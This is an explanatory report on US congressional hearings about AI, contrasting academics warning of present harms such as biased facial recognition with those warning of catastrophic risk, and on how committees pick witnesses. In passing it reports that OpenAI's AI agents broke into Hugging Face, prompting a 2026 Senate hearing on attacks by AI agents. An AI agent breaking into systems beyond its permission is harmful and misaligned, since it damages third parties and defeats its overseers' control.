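# Academic witnesses on present harms and catastrophic risk of AI before the US Congress

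## Two groups of academic witnesses and the hearings where they spoke

US congressional committees hold hearings to gather information for new laws and to oversee government agencies. Invited witnesses testify and then answer members' questions, usually in public. University researchers have long testified at these hearings, and since 2019 they have given two kinds of warning about artificial intelligence (AI). One concerns harm that AI systems already cause, such as when a face-matching program points police to the wrong person or software unfairly refuses someone credit. The other concerns harm that more capable systems may cause later, up to human extinction. Researchers have argued for years, mostly outside Congress, over which deserves attention first.

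Two hearings fall near opposite ends of this range. On 22 May 2019 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform held a hearing on how facial recognition affected civil rights and liberties. The printed record, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), lists five witnesses. Joy Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group concerned with bias in AI. Andrew Ferguson taught law at the University of the District of Columbia, and Clare Garvie worked at a privacy centre in Georgetown University's law school. The other two were a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and a former president of a national organisation of Black police executives. The technology was already in use. The chairman, Elijah Cummings, a Democrat from Baltimore, said that police in his city had used it to find and arrest protesters in 2015.

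On 25 July 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing on "principles for regulation" of AI. The committee's page for the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists three witnesses: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told them that "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" gripped the people he met, and that the witnesses' written statements had reinforced such fears (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Unlike the 2019 panel, this one included someone from an AI company but no civil liberties lawyer.

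### What the two labels mean

In this report, a *present-harms witness* is one who warns mainly about damage AI already does, such as bias, wrongful arrest or unfair denial of credit. A *catastrophic-risk witness* is one who warns mainly about mass-casualty misuse (such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon), extinction, or *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

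Official congressional witness lists give a name, a title and an employer, but don't label anyone "AI ethics" or "AI safety". Analysts borrowed those labels from a division among researchers, and they draw the line in slightly different places. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that uses language models to sort research papers, defines "AI ethics" as covering harms to people and groups, among them discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. It defines "AI safety" as covering work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The paper calls these definitions "our main design decision". It classifies research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the research treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems, so its finding that research on race belongs to ethics is partly a result of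 its definitions. Sorting witnesses by their main warnings creates the same problem, because the groups will then differ in their main warnings by definition. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the names "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" only "for the sake of convenience", and mentions that some people count alignment research as a third camp.

The division among researchers also appears in their published work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, in which each field linked mostly within itself and had only fragile connections to the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the two fields' vocabularies and places algorithmic bias and fairness on the ethics side. Most work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside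 a model, belongs to safety alone. The paper also finds overlaps in the risks the fields study and the remedies they propose.

Testimony blurs the line further, because witnesses answer to a whole committee and seldom keep to one research programme. Bengio's opening statement in July 2023 covered discrimination, which he called an immediate risk, as well as disinformation and loss of control of superhuman systems. Amodei's written testimony ordered risks by time, with bias, privacy and misinformation first, misuse of science and engineering skills next, and autonomous systems that threaten humanity last. Present-harms witnesses also discuss the future. Ferguson, on the 2019 panel, urged Congress to legislate with an eye to surveillance systems that would combine and share data in ways nobody had yet seen. "Present harms" therefore describes what a witness emphasises, and a witness with that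 label may still have views about the future. By that test, Bengio and Russell belong with the catastrophic-risk witnesses and Ferguson with the present-harms ones. Some people fit neither label comfortably, such as Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, who testified in 2024 at a hearing about the future of the news business.

### Who counts as an academic

In this report, an *academic witness* is someone who testifies while holding a university post or doing university research. Russell, Bengio and Ferguson clearly meet this definition, but several of the best-known witnesses are harder to classify.

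The 2019 record lists Buolamwini as founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, with no university beside her name. But she introduced herself to the committee as a researcher "based at MIT", the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she was still working towards her doctorate. The studies she described were her MIT research, so she meets the second half of the definition. Garvie's case is similar, since she was a senior associate at a law school centre and not a professor. Gary Marcus, who testified in May 2023 beside the chief executive of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, was a professor emeritus at New York University, meaning he had left the regular faculty. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, testified in 2024 as director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre.

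The number of academic witnesses depends on how an analyst classifies them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) categorized every witness at six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings held in 2023 and 2024. She put Marcus and Bengio, who is a full professor, under "Academia, Tech Industry" and Toner under "Academia, formerly Tech Industry". If only people with current faculty posts count as academics, the first hearing in the series had none. Leach's totals need care because she reports in one place that 21 people testified and in another that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. Her broader point that companies outweighed universities on these panels still holds under any reasonable recount.

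Researchers who work outside universities do not count as academic witnesses here, however much research they do. This exclusion has begun to matter more. On 30 September 2026 a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists as witnesses the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a small research nonprofit, also testified (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). The university witness was Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Counting only academics therefore leaves out much of the warning about loss of control that senators heard that afternoon.

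### How a hearing runs

Committees invite witnesses, and both the majority and the minority have a say in the list. Witnesses then submit written testimony. Senate rules generally require it at least a day before the hearing, and committees often ask for it one to three days before, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees seldom limit its length. Staff may summarise it for members and draft questions from it. Some also talk to witnesses beforehand about procedure, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in a companion guide. The House follows much the same routine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), but it also requires non-government witnesses to disclose recent federal grants and contracts, under a rule known as Truth in Testimony.

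At the hearing, the chair and often the *ranking member* (the senior member of the minority party) make opening remarks, and the chair introduces the witnesses. Most committees rarely require an oath at legislative hearings and use it more in investigations. But Cummings in 2019 and Blumenthal in 2023 both swore in their witnesses, and Blumenthal called this his committee's custom.

Each witness then gives a short oral statement, typically about five minutes, which condenses the written one and can change how the witness comes across. Amodei's written testimony in July 2023 covered all three of his time periods, but he told the senators he would concentrate on the middle one, and he spent much of his time on biological weapons. Someone who read only the transcript would learn little about his views on bias. The printed record of the 2019 hearing also leaves out the witnesses' written statements,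 referring readers to an online repository, so the transcript alone gives a less complete account of each witness's case.

Questions take up most of a hearing, especially in a large committee. House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes with each witness. Senate rules set no limit, though several committees have adopted a five-minute one. The parties usually take turns in order of seniority, while some committees go by order of arrival. The 2019 record lists 31 members present. At five minutes each, they would have needed more than two and a half hours, and the whole session lasted just under three. Witnesses there mostly gave short answers to members' questions.

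Smaller subcommittees leave witnesses more room to raise their own concerns. Near the end of the July 2023 hearing, Josh Hawley, the ranking Republican, asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately, and Blumenthal then invited closing thoughts on anything the panel had not had a chance to raise. Answers to open questions like these are useful evidence of each witness's priorities.

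After the hearing, members can send *questions for the record*, which witnesses answer in writing. Cummings gave members five legislative days (days on which the House is in session) to submit them, and Blumenthal kept the record of his hearing open for two weeks. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days. The published hearing record may also include the written answers, charts, and letters from people who did not testify.

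### The main hearings, 2019 to 2026

The table below lists ten hearings and the university witnesses on each panel. The entries for May 2019, July 2023 and September 2026 come from the committees' lists, and those for the other Judiciary hearings come from Leach's appendix. The May 2025 entry comes from Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*, and the June 2026 entry from Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. An asterisk marks a borderline case.

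| Date | Committee | Topic | Academic witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | House Oversight and Reform | Facial recognition, civil rights and liberties | Andrew Ferguson (University of the District of Columbia); Joy Buolamwini* (MIT); Clare Garvie* (Georgetown) |
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Rules for AI | Gary Marcus* (New York University, emeritus) |
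| July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Principles for regulation | Stuart Russell (Berkeley); Yoshua Bengio (Montréal) |
| September 2023 | Same subcommittee | Legislating on AI | Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| January 2024 | Same subcommittee | The future of journalism | Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York) |
| April 2024 | Same subcommittee | Election deepfakes | None |
| September 2024 | Same subcommittee | Insiders' perspectives | Including Helen Toner* (Georgetown) |
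| May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Competition with China and computing capacity | None |
| June 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | Frontier models, AI agents and cybersecurity | None |
| September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Attacks by AI agents | Paul Ohm (Georgetown) |

This selection is uneven, since six of the ten rows come from a single subcommittee. The gap between 2019 and 2023 does not mean that Congress ignored AI in those years. A panel marked "None" could still include critics of the industry. The June 2026 witnesses included an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alongside representatives of Google and an association of AI developers. The May 2025 panel, by contrast, consisted entirely of company executives.

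The table also leaves out events that resemble hearings. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee invited executives and academics to a roundtable, and AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members of both parties voicing fears ranging from pornographic fakes to human destruction. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders hosted the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Montréal researcher David Krueger at the Capitol, on a panel he convened himself rather than through a committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that they warned AI could wipe out humanity.

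The largest omission is the nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised after the first Judiciary hearings. The Senate has released no comprehensive record of them and no official transcript of what academics told senators there. Merve Hickok, who had testified before the House Oversight Committee in March 2023, and the privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg objected and asked Schumer to publish the materials. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) repeat the complaint in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, this time for the leader who takes over in January 2027.

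## How committees come to hold AI hearings and choose the witnesses

Academics testify about AI only when a committee asks them to. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, has most of the power to decide whether to hold a hearing and what it will be about. The minority has a smaller say, which the rules of both chambers protect.

### From a topic to a witness list

The chair picks the subject. In a checklist for Senate staff, the Congressional Research Service (2009) recommends starting with a memo to the chair that covers the hearing's scope and expected outcome, possible witnesses and "political considerations", so the topic and the witness list are developed together.

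Staff then look for candidates in government, universities, companies and interest groups, and often interview them before the committee commits to inviting them. Nobody has a right to testify, according to the Congressional Research Service's House guide, so a professor with an urgent warning can't testify without an invitation. Staff have to know of the professor first, which probably favours researchers who are already in the news or have testified before.

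House staff usually phone the witness, and the chair then sends a formal letter. The letter gives the subject and date, and may also limit the length of the oral statement and specify which aspects of the issue the witness should address. The committee may therefore ask a researcher who worries about both bias and human extinction to discuss only one of them.

Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they may call only people with a particular point of view. Neither chamber requires a committee that hears about biased hiring software to hear about loss of control as well, or the reverse. Some committees set stricter standards. Under the Senate Finance Committee's rules, staff must aim for a balance of views early in the hearings, and every member may choose witnesses.

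Committees also decide the format and the order of speakers. Staff may seat people who disagree on one panel, or schedule an academic after an opponent so that the academic can reply. They place celebrities carefully because celebrities attract press coverage. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) require that members receive a memo at least three days before a hearing, with each witness's background and the reasons for the appearance.

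### The minority's right to call witnesses

When a House committee holds a hearing on a measure or matter, House Rule XI, clause 2(j)(1), entitles the minority members to call their own witnesses on that subject during at least one day of the hearing. A majority of the minority members must ask the chairman for this before the hearing is completed.

The Senate's equivalent is Rule XXVI, paragraph 4(d), printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. As in the House, a majority of the minority members must ask the chairman before the hearing ends. They may then "call witnesses selected by the minority to testify" during at least one day of the hearing. The main difference is that the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee.

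Congress wrote the House minority's right to call witnesses into the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea to a joint committee that had studied Congress's workings five years earlier. Committees already honoured most minority requests by custom. The House Rules Committee wanted to turn the custom into a right, but didn't intend to authorise "delaying tactics".

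Members seldom invoke the rule formally. It works mainly as a threat, because a majority that refuses the minority's witnesses may have to hold another day of hearings. Usually the two staffs negotiate, and the majority invites the people the minority wants. In April 2017, however, the minority used the rule, and the House Financial Services Committee held a second day of hearings on a bill to loosen financial regulation. Some House committees consider the rule satisfied once the chair has let the minority call one witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

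Even when the minority forces an extra day of hearings, the chair sets the date and place and decides whether witnesses appear singly or together and whether they testify under oath. The committee also judges what is relevant and can refuse testimony that strays from the announced subject. Choosing the subject therefore gives a party more influence than choosing a witness. If the minority asked to bring a specialist in extinction risk to a hearing on facial recognition, for example, the majority could rule the testimony off topic.

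These negotiations leave little public trace, and a reader of an official witness list often can't tell which party asked for a particular professor.

### Invitation and subpoena

A witness can decline an invitation to testify, but a subpoena is a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. Committees use subpoenas mainly in investigations. They seldom need one for a policy hearing, because most people welcome the chance to put their views before Congress.

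Most House committees let the chair approve a subpoena alone, though many require the chair to consult or notify the ranking member. In the Senate, the chair usually needs the ranking member's agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) describes this pattern for the Congress that ends in January 2027. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee is an exception because its Republican chair gained the power to issue subpoenas alone at the start of that Congress, as two lawyers explained in Bloomberg Law.

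In practice, the power to compel testimony matters far more for company executives than for professors. If a university researcher declines an invitation, the committee can easily find another who knows the same literature. But only a handful of people may be able to explain what happened inside a company during a security incident.

The minority can't issue a subpoena on its own. It has the right to call witnesses, but they may decline, and the committee doesn't have to compel them to come.

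### Which committee takes up which AI question

Each committee has a *jurisdiction*, the subjects it may handle under its chamber's rules (Rule X in the House, Rule XXV in the Senate). Neither chamber has a standing committee on AI, so a chair who wants to hold an AI hearing has to connect it to a subject the committee already covers.

| Committee | Subjects that bring AI before it |
|---|---|
| House Oversight | Conduct of federal agencies, including surveillance and civil rights |
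| House Judiciary | Civil liberties, policing, the courts |
| House Financial Services | Banks and lending, including automated credit decisions |
| House Science | Federal research and technical standards |
| Senate Judiciary | Legal liability, online platforms, privacy |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Federal computer systems, security, emergencies |
| Senate Commerce | The Commerce Department, technology industries, competition |

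Committee jurisdictions overlap. A program that refuses loans on racial grounds could come up at House Financial Services as a lending issue or at House Judiciary as a civil rights issue, and House Oversight can investigate almost anything. Still, which committee holds the hearing affects whom staff call. Staff on a lending committee will think of credit researchers before researchers who study loss of control of AI, and staff on a security committee will probably do the opposite.

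The ten hearings tabulated earlier offer a rough test of whether a committee's jurisdiction determines which kind of academic testifies. Two of them seem to fit that explanation, but their dates could explain the difference equally well. House Oversight held a hearing on facial recognition and civil rights in 2019, and a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held one on attacks by AI agents in 2026. In the seven years between them, ChatGPT was released and many people became worried about advanced AI.

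The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology gives a better comparison, because it held six of the ten hearings within about 16 months. Blumenthal chaired it throughout and its jurisdiction didn't change, but its academic witnesses varied widely. It heard Russell and Bengio on advanced AI, then Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who studies privacy, and then Jarvis on journalism. Its panel on election deepfakes had no academics. The topic of each hearing explains these choices better than the committee's name does.

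Jurisdiction alone does not explain the Senate Commerce Committee's choice of witnesses. The committee oversees the department that employs the government's own AI safety researchers, but its May 2025 panel, on competition with China, consisted only of company executives. Yet by September 2026 its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, was negotiating over a bill on severe AI risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and to send in government auditors.

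Senators also pursue the same interests on different committees. Josh Hawley was Blumenthal's ranking member in 2023, when the two heard testimony from Russell and Bengio. By September 2026 he led a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, not an obvious place for AI policy. He used it to investigate OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and to hold the September hearing on attacks by AI agents.

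On this evidence, jurisdiction limits the topics a chair can plausibly choose, and the chair's own interests strongly influence the choice among them. The evidence is thin because ten selected hearings can't show how often each committee invites each kind of witness, and none of the ten came from House Financial Services, House Judiciary or House Science. A proper test would require classifying every witness at every AI hearing since 2019 by main warning.

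### What political scientists have found

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022), the largest study of witness selection, covers 74,082 hearings on AI and many other subjects, with 755,540 witnesses, from 1960 to 2018. It sorts witnesses into 18 types by employer. Federal officials were the largest group, at about 25 per cent. Universities and think tanks, counted together, supplied about 8.5 per cent, slightly less than corporations. The university and think-tank share rose gradually over the period, while the total number of witnesses fell to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

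They also checked whether the type of witness affects what members hear. Using House transcripts, they counted words associated with analysis, such as those in information-seeking questions, as a share of everything a witness said. Officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious representatives lowest. The measure is crude, since a witness can use analytical vocabulary and be wrong. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923.

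The more useful results concern when committees turn to researchers. For these results, the three authors studied House legislative hearings and, where they could, compared hearings within the same issue areas, committees and periods.

Committees called relatively more researchers, officials and corporations when a hearing was not about a specific bill. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses and a wider mix of them, with larger shares from trade associations, labour unions and membership groups. Ban and colleagues take this to mean that committees seek expertise while they are still learning and then, once a bill exists, want to know who will support or oppose it. The AI hearings with the best-known academics fit this account, since they were about principles and risks. If Congress moves on to detailed bills, committees may call fewer professors and more representatives of organised interests.

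Party control also affected who testified. When the president's party didn't control the House, the share of officials on panels fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of researchers rose by two points from an average of 9.3 per cent. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had made a priority. The study suggests that a majority is less willing to give the other party's administration a platform, so it looks for expertise elsewhere. After Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 under a Republican president, this result would predict slightly more academic witnesses, about one extra researcher for every fifty witnesses.

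The study found that Democratic House majorities called more union witnesses and fewer trade association witnesses than Republican majorities did, but not measurably more or fewer researchers.

A third result concerns Congress's ability to find experts. The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency, studied new technologies for committees and helped them sort through competing scientific opinions until the new Republican majority in the House closed it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and Science, with the others before and after the closure. The two committees' use of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the earlier average, and it stayed lower in the Congresses that followed.

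That result suggests that inviting academics requires staff who know the field, but two committees are limited evidence for a general claim. House leaders also cut committee staff that year, so the closure may not explain all of the decline.

In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue more broadly that partisanship and close competition for power shape what legislators learn. Their article is better evidence of how often Congress turns to researchers than of how it chooses between researchers who disagree. It can't settle which academics get invited to AI hearings, because its data stop in 2018, it groups universities with think tanks, and it classifies people by employer, so Ferguson and Russell would fall into the same category.

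### Ways round the committee list in 2026

Members who don't control a committee have other, less powerful ways to put a warning before Congress. After the July incidents with AI agents, Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led House Democrats in writing to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, on 10 August 2026. They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath at public hearings, and they wanted Americans to hear from "independent experts on the dangers posed by this technology".

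Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, explains why the letter went to Johnson. Members of the minority can't convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, and Republicans controlled the schedule. The minority witness rule applies only to hearings the majority has already called. Even at such a hearing, the chair would have decided whether to require the oath the Democrats asked for.

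Casar's group also wrote to the companies, with 23 questions and a deadline of 24 August. Members of either party can send such letters, but a company that ignores one from the minority faces no subpoena. In the Senate in September, Hawley, as a subcommittee chairman, told OpenAI that he was opening an investigation, and he could hold hearings on it. Blumenthal, now in the minority, wrote to ask the company for information, as the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported. Hawley's hearing included independent experts of the kind House Democrats had requested, but it was held in the Senate and a Republican set its terms.

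Another workaround is to hold an event that isn't a hearing. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto; Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had appeared at Sanders's event in April; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No AI company had a speaker on the programme.

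Because Sanders didn't have to negotiate with a chair, he could choose three people known for warning about advanced AI, none of whom is mainly a critic of bias or unfair automated decisions. Hinton and Tegmark have university ties, so senators heard academic warnings about extinction directly. But a private briefing leaves no public hearing record, and the minority witness rule doesn't apply to it, so a senator who thought the speakers were exaggerating had no right to add a speaker who disagreed.

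### The proposed Senate committee on AI

Some senators want a bipartisan select committee on AI, a panel created for that one purpose. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Senate leaders on 9 September 2026 to set one up in the next Congress. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, made a similar request on 24 September. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, quotes his complaint that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", since it cuts across security, energy, finance, communications and jobs, among other subjects. The committee he proposed would hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them.

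Luján cited the July incidents and AI researchers' warnings, but cautioned that Congress shouldn't assume every prediction would come true. His letter didn't say who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would cover.

After the November election, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, put the proposal to both candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, in a letter of 19 November. He wanted the committee to have "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. His agenda leaned towards severe risks. It included outside evaluation of AI systems, protection against cyber and biological threats, and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. He also mentioned young people's job prospects, energy bills and inequality.

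The reactions described in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* followed the interests of existing committees fairly closely. A chair who already holds hearings on AI has reason to be wary of a rival committee. Van Hollen, who was seeking votes for leader, supported the idea. Ron Wyden, in line to chair Finance, wanted to see the details first. Sanders, who expects to chair the health, education and labour committee, didn't immediately endorse it. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", although he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

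A select committee's effect on the mix of witnesses would depend on decisions nobody has made. It could give staff time to learn the field and bring together witnesses who would otherwise testify before different committees. It could also narrow the debate if its founders defined its task as preventing catastrophe, since a witness on biased lending might then seem off topic. The Senate's rules on notice and written statements would apply to it, but Rule XXVI gives subpoena power to standing committees, so the resolution creating it would have to specify whether it could compel executives to appear. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still hadn't decided whether to create it.

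## The case for present harms: bias, civil rights and accountability

Witnesses concerned with present harms made their fullest case at two House hearings five weeks apart in 2019, before the Oversight and Science committees, and at a Senate Judiciary hearing in September 2023. They argued that AI systems already make harmful mistakes, that the people harmed usually can't contest them, and that the law imposes few duties on the companies and agencies responsible. They wanted *algorithmic accountability*, which would require those who build or use automated decision systems to test, explain and answer for the systems' effects. Several also argued that an accurate system could do as much damage as a faulty one, so better engineering would not resolve their concern.

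### Buolamwini's audits of face analysis

In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told the House Science Committee about face-tracking code she had found online as a master's student at MIT. The code worked on her lighter-skinned colleagues but detected her own face consistently only when she wore a white mask. Her thesis grew out of that experience. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, another computer scientist, published *Gender Shades*, an audit of face-analysis products that companies were already selling.

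The audit tested how accurately each product labelled the people in a set of photographs as male or female. In a separate *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* for House Oversight, Buolamwini (2019) explained that she used portraits of members of parliament, who are public figures with known identities and whose pictures appear on government websites under permissive licences. She counted mistakes separately by gender and by skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology.

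Researchers had generally reported one overall figure. In 2014 Facebook researchers announced 97.35 per cent accuracy on the leading test of face recognition, but 77.5 per cent of the people in that test were male and 83.5 per cent were White, so a system could do badly on Black women and still score well. Buolamwini told the House Oversight Committee that one collection from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, was 75 per cent male and 80 per cent lighter-skinned. She called it "a pale male data set".

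Her own breakdown showed that the products misjudged no more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women the error rate rose above 30 per cent in the worst case. Among women with the skin types associated with being Black it reached 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

These figures measure how well software guesses gender, but police use the technology to identify people. Buolamwini answered that identification is harder, because the software has to pick one face out of thousands or millions. She also cited tests of face recognition itself, which are more direct evidence about policing than the better-known gender audit. A government-backed study of 11 commercial systems, published in February 2019, found that the amount of light a person's skin reflects affected accuracy more than any other factor it examined. NIST's April 2019 report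 found that the average system did worse on people under 17 and over 71.

Researchers at IBM and Microsoft checked the audit's findings. They couldn't accept the licence terms on Buolamwini's photographs, so they followed the paper's instructions to assemble similar sets and got similar results. Both companies then improved their products. In a follow-up audit in January 2019, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found that the gaps had narrowed, but the products still did better on lighter faces than darker ones and on men than women, and they did worst on women of colour.

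The follow-up also covered Amazon, whose product made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Amazon attacked the study. According to Buolamwini, two executives made false claims about it, including that she hadn't made her method available, when her thesis had been public since 2017. More than 70 researchers defended the audit of racial and gender bias in an open letter in 2019. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who testified in 2023 as a catastrophic-risk witness.

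Staff at various companies told Buolamwini why their companies had not caught the problem earlier. Some junior employees had noticed it, but their managers had other priorities. One head of quality assurance regretted not testing on darker faces, which the company had skipped because it could make sales without the extra effort. Buolamwini concluded that more diverse teams would help, but that companies also needed outside oversight.

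### How a tiny error rate produces a wrong suspect

A police face search compares faces instead of guessing gender. The software converts the face in an investigator's picture into a set of numbers, does the same for every face in a database, and scores how similar each database face is to the one in the picture. Faces that score above a chosen threshold count as matches. Lowering the threshold makes the search less likely to miss the culprit but more likely to return innocent people, so whoever sets it decides how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

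Neema Singh Guliani, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer on the 2019 panel, described a test in which her organisation spent about $12 using Amazon's product to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mug shots. It matched 28 members, including three on the committee she was addressing, to the wrong person.

If the ACLU used one photograph of each of the 535 members, the software made about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000). If each of the 28 members matched one mug shot, the software got about two comparisons in a million wrong. Even at that error rate, it wrongly matched about one member in nineteen to someone the police had arrested, because it compared each photograph with 25,000 mug shots.

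A larger database makes this worse. Jim Jordan, the ranking Republican, used Ohio, which he said had about 10 million drivers, as an example of the photographs the FBI might get from state licence offices. At two errors per million comparisons, a single search of 10 million faces would return about 20 innocent people. About 95 per cent of the matches would be wrong if the software also found the culprit, and all of them would be wrong if the culprit had no Ohio licence.

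If a stricter threshold cut the error rate a hundredfold, the same search would turn up an innocent person a little under one time in five. But it would also miss the culprit more often, especially when the picture came from a poor camera.

Unequal error rates affect which innocent people are falsely matched. If a group made up a tenth of the database and its members were falsely matched ten times as often as everyone else, that group would account for just over half of the false matches. The tenfold gap is hypothetical, but any group with a higher false match rate would be overrepresented among the false matches.

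The ACLU's test is better evidence for this arithmetic than for a judgment of Amazon's product. Guliani's opening statement didn't mention the threshold, and a stricter one would have produced fewer false matches. But the test may also have understated errors in police use, because the ACLU used clear portraits and police often have much worse pictures.

Buolamwini cited a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that South Wales Police had stored the faces of more than 2,400 people whom facial recognition software had misidentified between May 2017 and March 2018. The force's false-positive rate of 91 per cent makes sense as a share of alerts, not of all faces scanned. A force could have a very low error rate per face and still find that nine in ten alerts were wrong.

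Garvie described an example from the sheriff's office in Washington County in which the person charged was someone the software had matched with 70 per cent confidence, although it had matched somebody else with 90 per cent. These scores measure the similarity between two pictures, not the probability of guilt, and in a large database many strangers can look alike. A defence lawyer would still want to know about the 90 per cent match.

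### Police practice and the courts

Garvie told the House Oversight Committee that police, as well as the software, caused errors by putting "garbage data" into the systems and expecting useful leads. New York police had searched for a beer thief using a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, and had edited suspects' pictures by pasting in eyes or mouths from other people's photographs. Some agencies submitted drawings. Officers sometimes went straight from a search result to an arrest, against their own departments' policies.

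She argued that Black Americans would bear most of these mistakes, partly for reasons unrelated to the software's accuracy. San Diego's police had used face recognition up to two and a half times as often on African Americans as on anyone else. Black people are also over-represented in the mug-shot databases that police search. If the software also makes more errors on Black faces, that widens a disparity that already exists.

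People accused after a face recognition search often don't learn about it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that could help it, and a list of other possible matches would seem to qualify. Yet Guliani said that during 15 years in which the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, used face recognition, the public defender never received such information under *Brady*. Companies also treat the workings of their software as trade secrets, so police may not be able to explain a match.

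Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia and a former law professor, asked why software is different from human witnesses, who often pick out the wrong person. Guliani replied that a lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away they were and whether they had been drinking. A lawyer cannot question an algorithm this way, and police often present its result as if it were perfect. This is a good reply, but it is mainly an argument for disclosure. If defendants received the threshold, the list of matches and the error rates, software might be easier to test than a human memory.

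Ferguson wanted Congress to act because he thought the courts would be too slow. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police usually need a warrant for records of where a phone has been. Ferguson thought the same reasoning might well cover cameras that track faces, but that the right case could take years to reach the Court. Guliani noted that the Court decided *Carpenter* about two decades after mobile phones appeared.

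He wanted to ban police from scanning the faces of people they had no reason to suspect, at least for ordinary law enforcement. A search for a particular suspect would need what he called "probable cause plus". Officers would have to swear to their grounds, as they do for a wiretap, limit the collection of other people's faces, and record what they did. Cities and states could add stricter rules.

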